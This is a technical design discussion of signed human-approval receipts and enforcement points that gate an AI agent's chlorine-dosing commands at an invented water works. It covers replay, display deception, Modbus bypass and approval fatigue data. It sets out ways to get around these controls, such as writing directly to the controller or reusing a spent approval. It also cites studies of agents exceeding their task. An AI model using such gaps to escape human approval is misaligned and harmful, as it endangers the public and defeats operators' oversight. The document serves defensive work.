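Morrison and Whiteside rely on an authorisation receipt for the approval. Schrock (2026) defines this receipt in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a work in progress.

The process starts with an action object, a short structured text that describes the request. For the burst main it might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Change setpoint |
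| Target | The chlorine setpoint on the dosing controller |
| Parameters | Value "3.0", units "mg/L", mode "automatic" |
| Initiator | DOSE-1 |
| Policy | Chlorine changes outside the band, version 4 |
| Requested at | 14:10:04 on 14 October 2026 |

Two programs could write the same content with different spacing or field order, which would produce different digests. Schrock therefore requires a canonical form, a fixed way of writing the text so that every program produces the same bytes for the same content. The software hashes those bytes, and the digest identifies the action.

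Schrock's rules reject any number that is not whole, so a setpoint of 3.0 has to be sent as text. But the texts "3.0" and "3.00" have different digests even though they describe the same dose, so the works has to settle on a number of decimal places.

Next, the approval software puts the digest into an authorisation context, which is what Okafor signs. The context names him as approver and includes a digest of the exact policy version, so an approval under version 4 does not count if the works has since moved to version 5. It also contains a nonce of at least 128 random bits and an audience field identifying the enforcement point that should check the approval. The enforcement point compares this field with its own configured address, so nobody can use an approval meant for one works at another with the same equipment.

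The context also has an expiry. In Schrock's example of a bank payment, the approver has 15 minutes. With the same limit, Okafor would have until 14:25. The expiry limits only when the command may start, not how long the controller keeps dosing to 3.0. If the works wants the higher dose to end at 20:00, it has to include that time in the action object and have equipment enforce it.

Okafor reads the request on a tablet. To approve it, he touches a hardware security key and enters his PIN, or uses a fingerprint reader. The key's chip then signs the digest of the context, using the same method as website passkeys. The private key stays in the chip, so neither DOSE-1 nor the firm that runs the approval service can sign for him. Schrock also allows keys held in ordinary software, which give less assurance. For older systems only, Schrock allows the firm to sign on Okafor's behalf after he logs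 in, but advises treating that signature as the firm's claim that he approved.

A correct PIN shows only that whoever entered it knew it. If Okafor had shared the PIN with the night supervisor and left the security key in a drawer, the supervisor could have approved the command, and the signature would look the same.

If Okafor declines, he signs the refusal, which ends only that attempt. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), another work in progress, distinguishes a refusal from a missing approval. A signed refusal is evidence that a named person said no, but a missing approval is not evidence of anything until someone signs a statement of where they searched and that they found nothing. DOSE-1 could still send a new request to the night supervisor a few hours after a refusal, so the works should show earlier refusals to the next approver.

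The works' policy may also require several approvers, for example any two of the water-quality engineer, the on-call manager and Okafor. Each signs a separate context with its own nonce, and a single signature gives no authority. All the contexts in one attempt to get approval share a random value that identifies that attempt. Suppose Okafor signs a first attempt that the engineer ignores. Five minutes later, after a call from the clinic, he refuses a second attempt that the engineer signs. Without the shared value, someone could combine Okafor's first signature with the engineer's and claim that both had approved the same attempt.

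The enforcement point receives these items beforehand as a bundle. The full receipt comes later and adds two things: a record that the approval has been used, and proof of a log entry. Morrison and Whiteside want the enforcement point to be able to check the approval against a log checkpoint, but Schrock deliberately leaves log proof out of the bundle. Implementers will need the two documents to agree on this.

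### Requirements B1 to B5

Morrison and Whiteside adopt five requirements from Schrock for deciding whether an approval counts.

| Requirement | Rule | What it prevents at the works |
|---|---|---|
| B1, digest grounding | Count an approval only if its signature verifies or its digest matches | DOSE-1 writes "approved by T. Okafor" in a comment field |
| B2, action agreement | The approved action must agree with the command | Someone attaches Okafor's approval of 3.0 mg/L to a request to stop the pump |
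| B3, verified versus accepted | Check the signature, and separately check that the plant chose beforehand to trust the issuer's key | An intruder issues a flawless approval under a key of their own |
| B4, fail-closed absence | Treat a missing approval as no approval | The command goes through because Okafor did not answer in time |
| B5, form consistency | If the envelope both contains an approval and refers to one elsewhere, the two must match | The enforcement point checks one approval and an investigator later finds another |

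B3 is probably the easiest to get wrong, because signature-checking software often reports only whether a signature is valid, and a hurried programmer may check nothing else. A signature made with a key that an intruder created would pass that check. The enforcement point therefore has to hold a list of trusted keys that came from the plant, not from whoever presented the command.

### 8.0 bar approved, 18.0 bar sent

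Das gives an example that tests B2. Somebody authorises a pressure setpoint of 8.0 bar on controller PIC-12, but the command that arrives would change the same setpoint to 18.0. In Das's design, the last software component that can refuse the command computes its digest and compares it with the digest of the authorised command. The digests differ, so the component refuses the command.

Morrison and Whiteside's wording of B2 would not catch this, because it requires the approval to agree with the command's "asset and verb". The asset is the setpoint on PIC-12 and the verb is to change it, whether the value is 8.0 or 18.0. An enforcement point could verify the approver's signature over the original action, find that the asset and verb agree, and forward the command with 18.0.

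| Change after approval | Comparing asset and verb | Comparing a digest that also covers value, units and mode |
|---|---|---|
| PIC-12 becomes PIC-13 | Caught | Caught |
| 8.0 bar becomes 18.0 bar | Missed | Caught |
| 8.0 bar becomes 8.0 megapascals, which is 80 bar | Missed | Caught |
| Somebody switches the controller from remote to local | Missed | Caught, if the check reads the current mode |

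Morrison and Whiteside probably intend the stricter check. They write elsewhere that the approval must bind a human to "this exact action", and they require a signature over a digest of the action. Schrock's original B2 also compares digests where the record contains them. But version 02 does not explicitly require the enforcement point to recompute the digest from the command it is about to send. A vendor could implement B2 as written and omit this step, so a buyer should test whether the system catches a value changed after approval.

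The mode matters because it describes the plant as well as the command. A technician who switches a controller to local mode expects nobody to operate it remotely. If the approval is valid only in remote mode, a command queued before the switch will fail when it arrives.

The controller at the works stores chlorine in hundredths of a milligram per litre, so when Okafor approves "3.0 mg/L", the gateway has to write 300. If someone has entered the wrong scale in the gateway, it might write 30, which the controller would read as 0.3 mg/L. The digests would still match, because they are compared before the gateway translates the value. Das requires the digest to account for scale as well as units. The gateway could also read the register back, convert the number and compare it with what Okafor signed.

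Where the check happens also matters, because with plain Modbus an intruder between the enforcement point and the controller could still change a value from 300 to 900. Das avoids most of this risk by making the comparison in the gateway that builds the Modbus message, and by treating any other route to the same register as an opening that the plant must close or at least list.

### The approver directory

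Okafor's signature proves that somebody used a key enrolled under his name. The link between that key and Okafor himself depends on the approver directory, the plant's signed list of approvers and their keys. Each entry has an identifier, a public key, the kind of key, the person's roles and the entry's start and end dates. In Schrock's design, the approval includes a compact proof that Okafor's entry is in the list, so the enforcement point can confirm this without a network connection. If Okafor loses his security key, the plant closes the old entry and adds a new one, and investigators can still check his earlier approvals against the old entry.

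Whoever controls this list can create approvers, just as an identity firm that supplied Ruiz's public key could sign false grants in her name. Schrock therefore requires the organisation itself to hold the key that signs the list. If the firm that runs the approval service maintains the list, every new entry needs a second signature, either from an administrator at the organisation or from a group of approvers already on the list. If only the firm has signed the list, a checker must treat the approval as merely the firm's claim.

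Schrock acknowledges that the project's reference software does not yet apply this last rule. The works would have to test this by enrolling a fake approver with only the firm's signature and checking that the enforcement point treats the resulting approval as a statement by the firm.

A small works could require both Ruiz and the chief executive to sign each entry. This also helps guard against enrolling the same person twice, which cryptography cannot detect. If Okafor is enrolled once under his full name and once as "shift supervisor", he can satisfy a two-person rule by himself.

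### When the screen shows one action and Okafor signs another

Suppose an intruder controls the tablet and makes it display a request for 2.3 mg/L, which Okafor considers harmless, while the action object he signs is for 3.0 mg/L. The signature is genuine and the command matches the signed object exactly, so B1 to B5 all pass. Schrock describes this kind of deception as the gravest risk in the protocol.

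In Schrock's first remedy, the signing software builds the display from the same bytes it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the organisation must also register the display template with its policy. The approver's signature then covers the template, so nobody can remove the units from the screen unnoticed. Above a threshold that the organisation sets, the important values must also appear on a second screen that the approval service's operator did not create. The works could do this cheaply with a small panel wired to the enforcement point, showing the current and requested chlorine setpoints.

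The signed context can also include a digest of what the software was supposed to display. A plant that requires this evidence can refuse an approval if the digest is missing or does not match. Schrock acknowledges that even a match does not prove that the tablet's screen showed those characters or that Okafor understood them.

Even an accurate display can fail if it shows the command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The equivalent at the works would be a prompt showing only "write 300 to register 12". Okafor needs to see that the command would raise chlorine from 1.8 to 3.0 mg/L and that the top of the plant's band is 2.2 mg/L.

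He may also need to know what DOSE-1 has already done that day, because changes that are each permitted can be harmful together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, including one that lists earlier actions in order of time and one that links the same facts by their cumulative consequence. For chlorine, the latter could show the product of concentration and contact time.

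Whether to show the approver the agent's own explanation is a harder question. Schrock lets an agent add up to 280 characters about why it is asking, which the software must display as plain text, separate from the action and labelled as unverified. But an approver may read the explanation and skip the rest. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that decides from the agent's text whenever the screen shows any. A trustworthy display of the action protected this approver only when the screen left out the explanation.

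Real people will not all behave like that, but the result is a good reason to keep persuasive text off the screen until Okafor has looked at the action. Schrock's format also requires the agent to choose one of six standard reasons, such as "uncertainty" or "magnitude", when it gives an explanation. The works could show only that reason, which would tell Okafor less but also limit what an intruder could do with it.

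### Approval without attention

Okafor may approve without reading the screen, even when it is accurate and complete. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, even when other information points against it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. The best recent measurements come from software development, where AI agents ask permission many times a day.

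Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

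Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a water plant supervisor whose neighbours drink the water has more reason to be careful. Still, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so fatigue cannot fully explain the misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, which suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can judge as a whole than with a single command in the middle of a task.

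Reviewers' habits can also change gradually in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on the software platform GitHub in 2025, with 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, ordered by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

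The agents may have improved during those months, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They consider habit the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. This is plausible, but reviewers who had learned to trust good work might sensibly comment less too.

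Letting people filter requests with their own rules does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reviewed an agent's actions directly, while others first wrote policies that decided which actions they would review. Those who reviewed actions directly approved 96 of the 238 prompts in which the agent was exceeding its task, or 40 percent. Those who wrote policies approved 133 of 199, or 67 percent. The policy writers saw only the prompts their policies sent them, so the comparison does not show that writing policies made people careless. Still, the works cannot assume that Okafor will examine a request more carefully because a rule selected it.

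Some people stop reviewing. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user's software had approved the action automatically, in some cases because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. Okafor could get a similar result by leaving his security key plugged in with the PIN on a note beside it.

### How many decisions fit into a shift

Suppose the works adds more agents, which together make 4,800 writes in an eight-hour shift, or ten a minute. If 1 percent of these writes need approval, Okafor must make 48 decisions per shift, or one every ten minutes. The table assumes that each decision takes him two minutes.

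| Share of writes needing approval | Decisions per shift | Average interval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | About 5 | 100 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 1 percent | 48 | 10 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 5 percent | 240 | 2 minutes | The whole shift |

At 1 percent, approvals take a fifth of Okafor's shift, time he also needs for running the plant. By the end of the day he has seen nearly 50 prompts. After about that many, Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in twenty. Okafor's prompts are spread over more time, which may help, but the interruptions could also cause problems. Two minutes per approval is also too short for the phone calls that a burst main requires.

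The average understates the workload in the worst periods. When a storm or a power failure disturbs the plant, twelve requests might arrive at once. At two minutes each, Okafor can finish seven before the requests expire at 15 minutes. The enforcement point correctly refuses the other five commands, but he will be tempted to approve all twelve in the first minute.

Schrock concludes that organisations should reserve signatures for dangerous and infrequent actions and handle high-volume actions with rules such as thresholds and rate limits. At the works, this means a well-chosen band and a target of perhaps five approvals a shift. If there are regularly more, the works should first look at why DOSE-1 so often proposes commands outside the band.

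A plant can also measure how attentively approvers review commands. Schrock suggests recording how long they take to sign, since someone who signs two seconds after a request appears probably hasn't read it carefully. A refusal rate of zero over several months may mean that the earlier checks are excellent or that approvers aren't evaluating the requests. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals by one person.

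Schrock's most direct test is a drill, run with the approvers' consent, in which the screen does not match the action. For example, the works could occasionally show Okafor a request for 30 mg/L and see whether he refuses. The drill has to use an action object that the enforcement point will always reject, because otherwise his approval could cause a real overdose.

An automated check could also help by reducing the number of bad requests that reach Okafor, given that Anthropic's check did much better than the company's testers. That result comes from coding commands, so the works would need to test any such check on dosing commands. Under version 02, the check could not replace Okafor's signature.

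### Two-person approval, permits to work and select-before-operate

Plants controlled dangerous actions long before they had AI agents. Under a permit to work, a responsible person authorises a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time. In lockout, workers hang their own locks on equipment they have isolated, so nobody can start it while they are inside. With select-before-operate, common in electricity networks, the control system sends one message to select a breaker and a second to operate it. Two-person approval requires a second human to agree before the action happens.

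| Practice | Needs a second person? | Covers the exact value? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to work | Usually, since one person issues it and another does the job | No, it covers a job |
| Select-before-operate | No | Yes, if the device compares the two messages |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Only if the second person sees the value and nobody can change it afterwards |
| Authorisation receipt | Yes, someone other than the agent | Yes, if the digest includes it |

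Das treats a permit as one input to the decision, never as authority for a particular write. A permit to work on the dosing pump this afternoon does not determine whether the setpoint should be 3.0. A permit can still be a reason to refuse a command. If a technician's lock is on the pump, the enforcement point should reject DOSE-1's command even if Okafor has signed it. It should check again when the command leaves any queue, because a permit can expire while the command waits.

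Select-before-operate protects well against a garbled message or an operator who clicks the wrong breaker, but it does little to stop a misled agent, which can select and operate the wrong breaker in two matching messages. Das would require authority for the selected point and value at the operate step, so that nobody can select with one value and operate with another.

Two-person approval is the control most similar to the receipt, and its value depends on how carefully each person checks the request. If both approvers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, 75 percent would still get past both. If each caught 90 percent, only 1 percent would get past both. The real result is likely to be worse than either calculation, because the second person may rely on the first signature. The works could reduce this risk by hiding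 each approver's decision from the other until both have answered.

Schrock forbids the initiator of an action from approving it, and acknowledges that this separation of duties does not stop two people from colluding or somebody from forcing an approver to sign. A person can also get around the rule more simply, by telling an agent to initiate the action. If Okafor tells DOSE-1 to raise the setpoint to 3.0 and then approves the request, the rule is satisfied because DOSE-1 is the initiator, but only one person has considered the change. Das's version has the same gap, since it lets an agent propose an action and a human check it.

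To close it, the approval software would have to know who gave DOSE-1 the instruction and exclude that person from approving. On the day shift, the water-quality engineer is down the corridor and can easily act as the second approver. At night Okafor's counterpart is alone, and the second approver would be an on-call manager at home who knows only what the request on their phone shows. The works might accept a single approver at night for values up to 2.5 mg/L and wake the manager for anything higher.

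## Checking the envelope before the command reaches the process

Okafor's signature on the request for 3.0 mg/L protects people only if the enforcement point checks it and can still stop the command. The enforcement point's location in the network therefore matters as much as what it checks.

### The last component that can refuse

Das puts the check in the last software component that can block a command before a physical output changes. If a command can bypass that component, the check is in the wrong place. The invented water works has four components where the check could go.

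| Place for the check | How a command could get around it |
|---|---|
| DOSE-1's own software | Another program on the same server contacts the controller directly |
| The boundary between the business and control networks | The command comes from a machine already on the control side |
| The gateway that turns requests into Modbus messages | Another machine sends Modbus to the controller |
| The controller | Someone reprograms the controller or uses its front panel |

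The controller would be the best place to check the envelope, because every command ends there, but a plain Modbus controller cannot check a signature. Ragnarsson and Mallett (2026), in *Performance Testing of ChaCha20-Poly1305 for Internet of Things and Industrial Control System*, explain that industrial systems commonly use unencrypted or unauthenticated protocols because they are older than practical lightweight cryptography. Faster processors and newer algorithms are making on-device encryption more practical, so future controllers may be able to check envelopes themselves. For now, the works has to check them at the gateway, where Das also puts the check for Modbus.

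Controllers normally accept Modbus on network port 502. Suppose the gateway refuses DOSE-1's request for 3.0 because Okafor has not signed it. An intruder on DOSE-1's server then connects directly to port 502 on the dosing controller and writes 300 to the chlorine register. The controller cannot distinguish this message from one sent by the gateway, so it raises the dose even though the gateway correctly refused the request and logged the refusal.

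To prevent this, the works has to make the gateway the only route from an agent to the controller. *OASNT-ENFORCE* (Thallapelly, 2026), a work in progress about human approval of web requests, requires a protected service to accept requests only from its enforcement point. Network isolation or mutual authentication can achieve this, but plain Modbus has no authentication, so the works has to use isolation. A firewall in front of the controller could accept connections only from the gateway and the supervisory server that carries Okafor's own commands.

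DOSE-1 must also have no account with write access on the supervisory server. If it could log in as an operator, it could send 3.0 as an ordinary operator command, and nothing would check for an envelope.

Okafor's route remains an exception. Das accepts such exceptions during a trial but wants the plant either to apply the same check to them eventually or to list them. In *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, a work in progress, Schrock (2026) would also list administrator access, emergency access, other protocols and queued commands. At the works, the list might include an engineer's laptop and the pump vendor's remote support line.

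*An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts*, another work in progress by Schrock (2026), reserves its strongest grade for systems in which the component that makes the change also checks the approval. Even a well-placed gateway in front of that component gets a lower grade, because anyone who controls the gateway's software can bypass the check. With a plain Modbus controller, the works can reach only the lower grade.

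### The checks for 3.0 mg/L

Version 02 does not define how to pack the five bindings into one message or the order of the checks. The sequence below is reconstructed from that version's requirements and from the procedures of Das and Schrock, and no draft prescribes it. Okafor signs at 14:18 on 14 October, and DOSE-1 then sends the command with its envelope. The approval expires at 14:25.

| Step | What the enforcement point does | Reason it records for a refusal |
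|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parses the message and rejects it if it is too long or contains two envelopes | Malformed |
| 2 | Looks up the target in its own table and builds the Modbus message it would send, with the value 300 | Unknown target |
| 3 | Translates that message back into an action, adds the controller's current mode and computes the digest | Incomplete action |
| 4 | Finds that 3.0 is outside the band, assigns the State-change class and looks for all five bindings | Missing binding |
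| 5 | Verifies DOSE-1's signature over the request, nonce and timestamp | Agent not authenticated |
| 6 | Checks that the timestamp is recent and the nonce is new, then stores the nonce | Old or repeated request |
| 7 | Finds Ana Ruiz's key and verifies her signature on the grant | No valid principal |
| 8 | Checks the grant's dates, agent, asset, verb and range of values | Outside the grant, with the field that failed |
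| 9 | Checks that the grant is not on the revocation list and that the list is recent enough | Revoked, or list too old |
| 10 | Verifies Okafor's signature, directory entry, policy version, audience and expiry | Approval not valid |
| 11 | Compares the digest from step 3 with the one Okafor signed | Action changed |
| 12 | Verifies the audit record and its reference to Okafor's approval | Record not valid |
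| 13 | Reads the controller's mode again and checks for locks and permits | Plant not ready |
| 14 | Marks the approval as spent and stores a note that it is about to send | Already spent, or storage failed |
| 15 | Sends the message from step 2 and reads the setpoint back | None, since it can no longer refuse |

The enforcement point builds the action itself in steps 2 and 3 because Schrock forbids it to copy the requester's digest unchecked. If DOSE-1 supplied both the command and the digest, a match would prove only that DOSE-1 was consistent. For web requests, Thallapelly also requires the enforcement point to forward exactly the bytes it checked. The works can do something similar by sending the message from step 2 unchanged.

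The signature check comes before the nonce check so that an intruder can't block a genuine command by using its nonce first. In Sharif's boiler example, the gateway instead checks the nonce before it verifies the agent's signature on the command. If the gateway also stored the nonce at that point, an intruder who had seen DOSE-1's nonce could send it first with a meaningless command, and the gateway would then refuse the genuine request as a repeat.

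A more serious weakness in Sharif's example is that the agent signs only the command, not the nonce or timestamp. Anyone who recorded the message could attach a new nonce and the current time, and the signature would still be valid. The signature in step 5 therefore has to cover the command, nonce and timestamp.

Step 10 depends on a random value that identifies the approval attempt. Schrock requires this value to come from the party relying on the approval or a component it trusts, never from whoever presents the approval. The enforcement point or a trusted server must therefore issue and store the value at 14:10, when DOSE-1 first asks for approval.

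Conditions can also change while a command waits. Schrock warns that an attacker may be able to alter an action between the check and the write. In Das's example, the final permission to write lasts five seconds. The works could use the same limit and restart the checks if the time runs out before step 14. Okafor would not need to sign again, because the enforcement point would not yet have used his approval.

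The recorded reasons should go to the people who run the plant. In Sharif's relief-valve example, the refusal sent to the unknown agent includes the trust level it would need and the valve's safety classification, both of which an intruder could use. Thallapelly requires every refusal to look the same to the sender and gives the reason only to the operator. But DOSE-1 then cannot correct an accidental error by itself, so someone has to read the log.

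The log should also distinguish failed checks from checks that the enforcement point could not complete. Schrock's approval procedure returns "refuse" when something is wrong and "indeterminate" when a required input is unavailable. Both results stop the command, but staff need to know whether to investigate a false signature or have a technician fix an outdated directory.

### An address with two meanings

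Step 2 relies on the plant's table of names and register addresses, where mistakes are easy to make. In Sharif's example, an agent lowers a boiler's burner setpoint by writing 780 to register 40001. The gateway puts 40001 directly into the Modbus message as hexadecimal 9C41. In customary Modbus notation, however, the leading 4 only marks the register type, so 40001 means the first register of that type, whose address in the message is 0.

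A small controller would probably reply with an error, because it has no register at address 40001. A larger one might accept the write and change something unrelated to the burner. Checking the signature or digest would not catch the mistake if the agent, the approver and the gateway had all used "40001".

Okafor should therefore approve a change to a named point, and only the gateway's table should contain addresses. Each entry should give the register type, the scale and the address exactly as it appears in the message. Someone who drops the leading 4 can still be off by one, because registers are numbered from 1 in the customary notation and from 0 in the message.

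### Using an approval once

Morrison and Whiteside require the enforcement point to record each approval as spent when it accepts it, and to refuse any later command that presents the same approval. The record has to survive a restart because power cuts are common in plants.

Suppose the setpoint goes to 3.0 at 14:18. At 14:21 the dialysis clinic calls to say it is not ready for the extra chlorine, and Okafor changes the setpoint back to 1.8 from his screen. A minute later the power dips and the enforcement point restarts. If it kept the list of spent approvals only in memory, the list is now empty. An intruder who controls DOSE-1 puts the old approval into a new envelope with a new nonce and the current time. The approval is valid until 14:25, so the setpoint returns to 3.0 just after Okafor decided against it.

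The list must identify the approval rather than its envelope. Otherwise the intruder could repack the approval and use it again without waiting for a restart. Schrock forbids identifying a spent approval by anything that changes with its packaging, such as the wrapper's digest or a retry number. Schrock's receipts use the random value issued for the approval attempt as the identifier, so one entry covers all the signatures when several people must approve.

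The enforcement point also has to update the list before it sends the command. Otherwise, someone could reuse the approval after a power loss between the two steps. With the list updated first, a power loss at that point only wastes the approval, and Okafor has to sign again.

Das's pseudocode marks the authority as used and changes the output in one atomic step, so either both happen or neither does. This could work if one device kept the list and drove the output. At the works, the list is in the gateway and the setpoint is in the controller, and Modbus cannot combine the two changes. Schrock does not claim to do this and requires the local update to come first.

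Old entries in the list of approval identifiers take up too little storage to need deleting. Five approvals a shift and three shifts a day come to 5,475 a year, which at 32 bytes per identifier adds less than 200 kilobytes. Keeping the entries also helps if a restart sets the clock to a past date, because expired approvals would then look current.

A complete list of used approvals in one gateway does not prevent reuse if another gateway can write to the same setpoint. Someone could present Okafor's approval to both, and each would accept it as new. Repeating a setpoint write may have no further effect, but repeating a command to add five litres of a chemical would double the dose. Morrison and Whiteside therefore require one enforcement point to handle all agent commands for an asset. The plant must refuse a command if more than one enforcement point could admit it.

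This rule makes backup equipment harder to design. A standby gateway like the one Sharif requires could accept an already used approval if it lacked the latest entries. Schrock allows several copies of an enforcement point if they share a durable record in which only one copy can claim each approval. If the copies lose contact with that record, they could use an approval twice, so Schrock requires them to refuse commands. A small works may be better off with a single gateway and, if it fails, Okafor at his screen while someone replaces it.

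### When nobody knows whether the command worked

Suppose the enforcement point sends the command at 14:18:40 and gets no reply. The message may never have arrived, or the controller may have changed the setpoint and its reply got lost. Morrison and Whiteside call this outcome unresolved. They say the enforcement point must not report the command as performed or as refused, and they consider "refused" the worse error because it implies that nothing reached the process. A night supervisor who read "refused" would assume the setpoint was still 1.8, even if the plant was dosing to 3.0.

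A crash can have the same result. If the enforcement point restarts and finds a note from step 14 with no recorded outcome, Schrock requires it to treat the outcome as unknown, because it cannot determine whether the message was sent. A timeout is not evidence that the command failed. Das's pseudocode has no "unknown" outcome, only permission or denial.

Schrock uses "indeterminate" both for an unavailable input in the approval check and for an unknown outcome after step 15. In the first case the enforcement point has sent nothing, but in the second the dose may already have changed. Software that treated the two alike could falsely reassure Okafor.

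The enforcement point can read the register, but the value shows only the current setpoint. Okafor could have entered 3.0 (a register value of 300) himself, or changed the setpoint back to 1.8 (a value of 180) after the command worked. Schrock leaves the outcome open until an authenticated response from the system that made the change matches the original command. A plain Modbus controller cannot send such a response, so some outcomes would stay open indefinitely.

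Morrison and Whiteside are less strict. They let the enforcement point determine the outcome from the process, but not by asking the agent. Okafor could normally run the plant on the register value and a rise at the chlorine analyser some minutes later, though an investigator might want more. The controller's ordinary reply is weaker evidence than the analyser's reading. Sharif's gateway reports "verified_and_executed" when the reply repeats the register and value, but this does not show that the burner's temperature changed.

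If the setpoint is still 1.8, DOSE-1 cannot resend the old command. Morrison and Whiteside treat a retry as a new control action that needs a new envelope, and a State-change retry also needs a new human decision. Okafor's first approval cannot be reused, even if the command had no effect. The works must therefore switch off automatic retries in the gateway's Modbus software, which would resend the command without anyone's approval.

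The rule is worth applying even to a setpoint, although writing 3.0 twice in a row has the same effect as writing it once. The facts can change while people investigate, as the clinic's call shows, and Okafor needs to know about an unreliable connection anyway. The rule is harder to defend at a remote site with a poor radio link. If somebody had to approve 48 commands a shift and one in ten had an unresolved outcome, retries would add about five decisions.

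### Checking envelopes without an outside connection

During an outage, the enforcement point relies on stored copies of keys and lists and refuses commands when a copy is too old. Morrison and Whiteside let each plant set the age limits. The works might choose these invented figures.

| Stored item | Age limit | What the enforcement point might miss |
|---|---|---|
| DOSE-1's public key | 30 days | The works has withdrawn the key after a break-in |
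| Ana Ruiz's public key | 30 days | Ruiz has lost her signing token |
| Revocation list for grants | 24 hours | The chief executive has revoked the grant |
| Approver directory | 7 days | Okafor has reported his security key stolen |
| Checkpoint of the audit log | 7 days | The log's operator has shown other people a different log |

The shortest limit determines how long DOSE-1 can keep working. If a flood cuts the connection just after an update at 08:00 on Monday, the revocation list becomes too old at 08:00 on Tuesday. The enforcement point then refuses all of DOSE-1's control actions, although the other copies are still good for days.

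The works can avoid most of this by keeping the sources inside the plant. It employs Ruiz and Okafor and runs DOSE-1, so its own server can supply the keys, the directory and the revocation list. It also needs a log that DOSE-1 can reach during the outage, because the envelope must contain proof that the log already holds the audit record. The enforcement point can use a stored checkpoint to help check that proof, but adding a new record still requires access to the log.

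An offline check can show that an approval is authentic, but not that it is still valid. Schrock forbids implementers from describing a receipt checked this way as "currently valid". If someone stole Okafor's security key and PIN on Tuesday, an enforcement point still using Monday's directory would accept the thief's approvals until it received an update.

For power grids, Sharif instead requires gateways in a cut-off part of the grid to keep operating with their stored revocation lists, however old those lists are. This keeps agents available during a blackout, but an agent that the plant has just revoked could keep issuing commands until the outage ends. Morrison and Whiteside's limit suits the works, where Okafor can control the dosing himself. A grid operator with hundreds of unstaffed substations might reasonably prefer Sharif's rule.

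All these limits depend on a correct clock. Suppose the enforcement point's clock gains two seconds a day and it rejects any timestamp more than 30 seconds from its own time, as in Sharif's example. After about 15 days it would refuse every genuine request. A time server inside the plant prevents this if DOSE-1, the approval software and the enforcement point all use it. Someone who tampered with that server might revive an expired approval by setting it back, or could make every approval expire by setting it forward, so Sharif requires authenticated time messages.

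### Blocking control without forging a command

The enforcement point refuses any command it cannot check, so an attacker can block commands without forging anything. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge this danger, propose stored keys and revocation lists as the remedy, and invite reviewers to look for gaps. An attacker could still cut the connection and wait until a stored copy of the keys or lists is too old, interfere with the clock, or fill the disk so that step 14 fails. An attacker could also flood the enforcement point with false signatures, keeping it too busy to check genuine ones.

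Refusing a command can cause harm. At 20:00 the repaired main is clean, and DOSE-1 requests a return from 3.0 to 1.8 mg/L. The 1.8 mg/L value is inside the permitted band and needs no approval, but the enforcement point still has to check the envelope. If it cannot, it refuses the command, and the controller keeps dosing to 3.0 mg/L.

Letting commands through when a check fails would be worse, because an attacker who could disrupt the checks could then send any dose the controller accepted. Schrock calls treating uncertainty as permission the most dangerous defect in an enforcement point, and adds that actions for which availability matters more than safety should not be placed behind one. That advice is of limited use in a water works, where availability is often part of safety because people can get ill if disinfection stops.

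The practical remedy is an alarm and Okafor's own route to the controller, which stays open because the firewall permits two machines. Sharif's gateway blocks all traffic when it fails, so the analyser's readings should not depend on such a gateway either.

However, an intruder who took over the supervisory server could also use Okafor's route, and the envelope would not help. The works has to protect that server with individual logins, remote access restrictions and limits in the controller. An end time in Okafor's approval also helps, because a controller that enforces it will return the setpoint to 1.8 even if the enforcement point has failed by then.

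### How long the checks take

In Sharif's boiler example, two signature checks take 1.6 of the 1.87 milliseconds, and the other ten checks take 0.27 milliseconds together. An envelope for a State-change action needs at least five signature checks: DOSE-1's request, Ruiz's grant, Okafor's approval, the approver directory and the log's checkpoint. At Sharif's speed of 0.8 milliseconds per signature check, the total for five is 5 × 0.8 + 0.27 = 4.27 milliseconds, if the other work still takes 0.27 milliseconds.

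The speed of a signature check depends on the hardware. Microchip's *Performance*, a manufacturer's data page, gives 3.1 milliseconds for the same type of signature in a security module running at 150 MHz.

| Signature checks | At 0.8 ms each | At 3.1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in Sharif's example | 1.87 ms | 6.47 ms |
| Five, for the envelope | 4.27 ms | 15.77 ms |
| Six, with a second approver | 5.07 ms | 18.87 ms |

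Sharif allows a gateway to add at most 5 milliseconds to a message, and less than 2 at the strictest conformance level. Five signature checks fit within the 5-millisecond limit at Sharif's speed, but adding a second approver pushes the total over it. On the slower hardware, even Sharif's example exceeds the limit.

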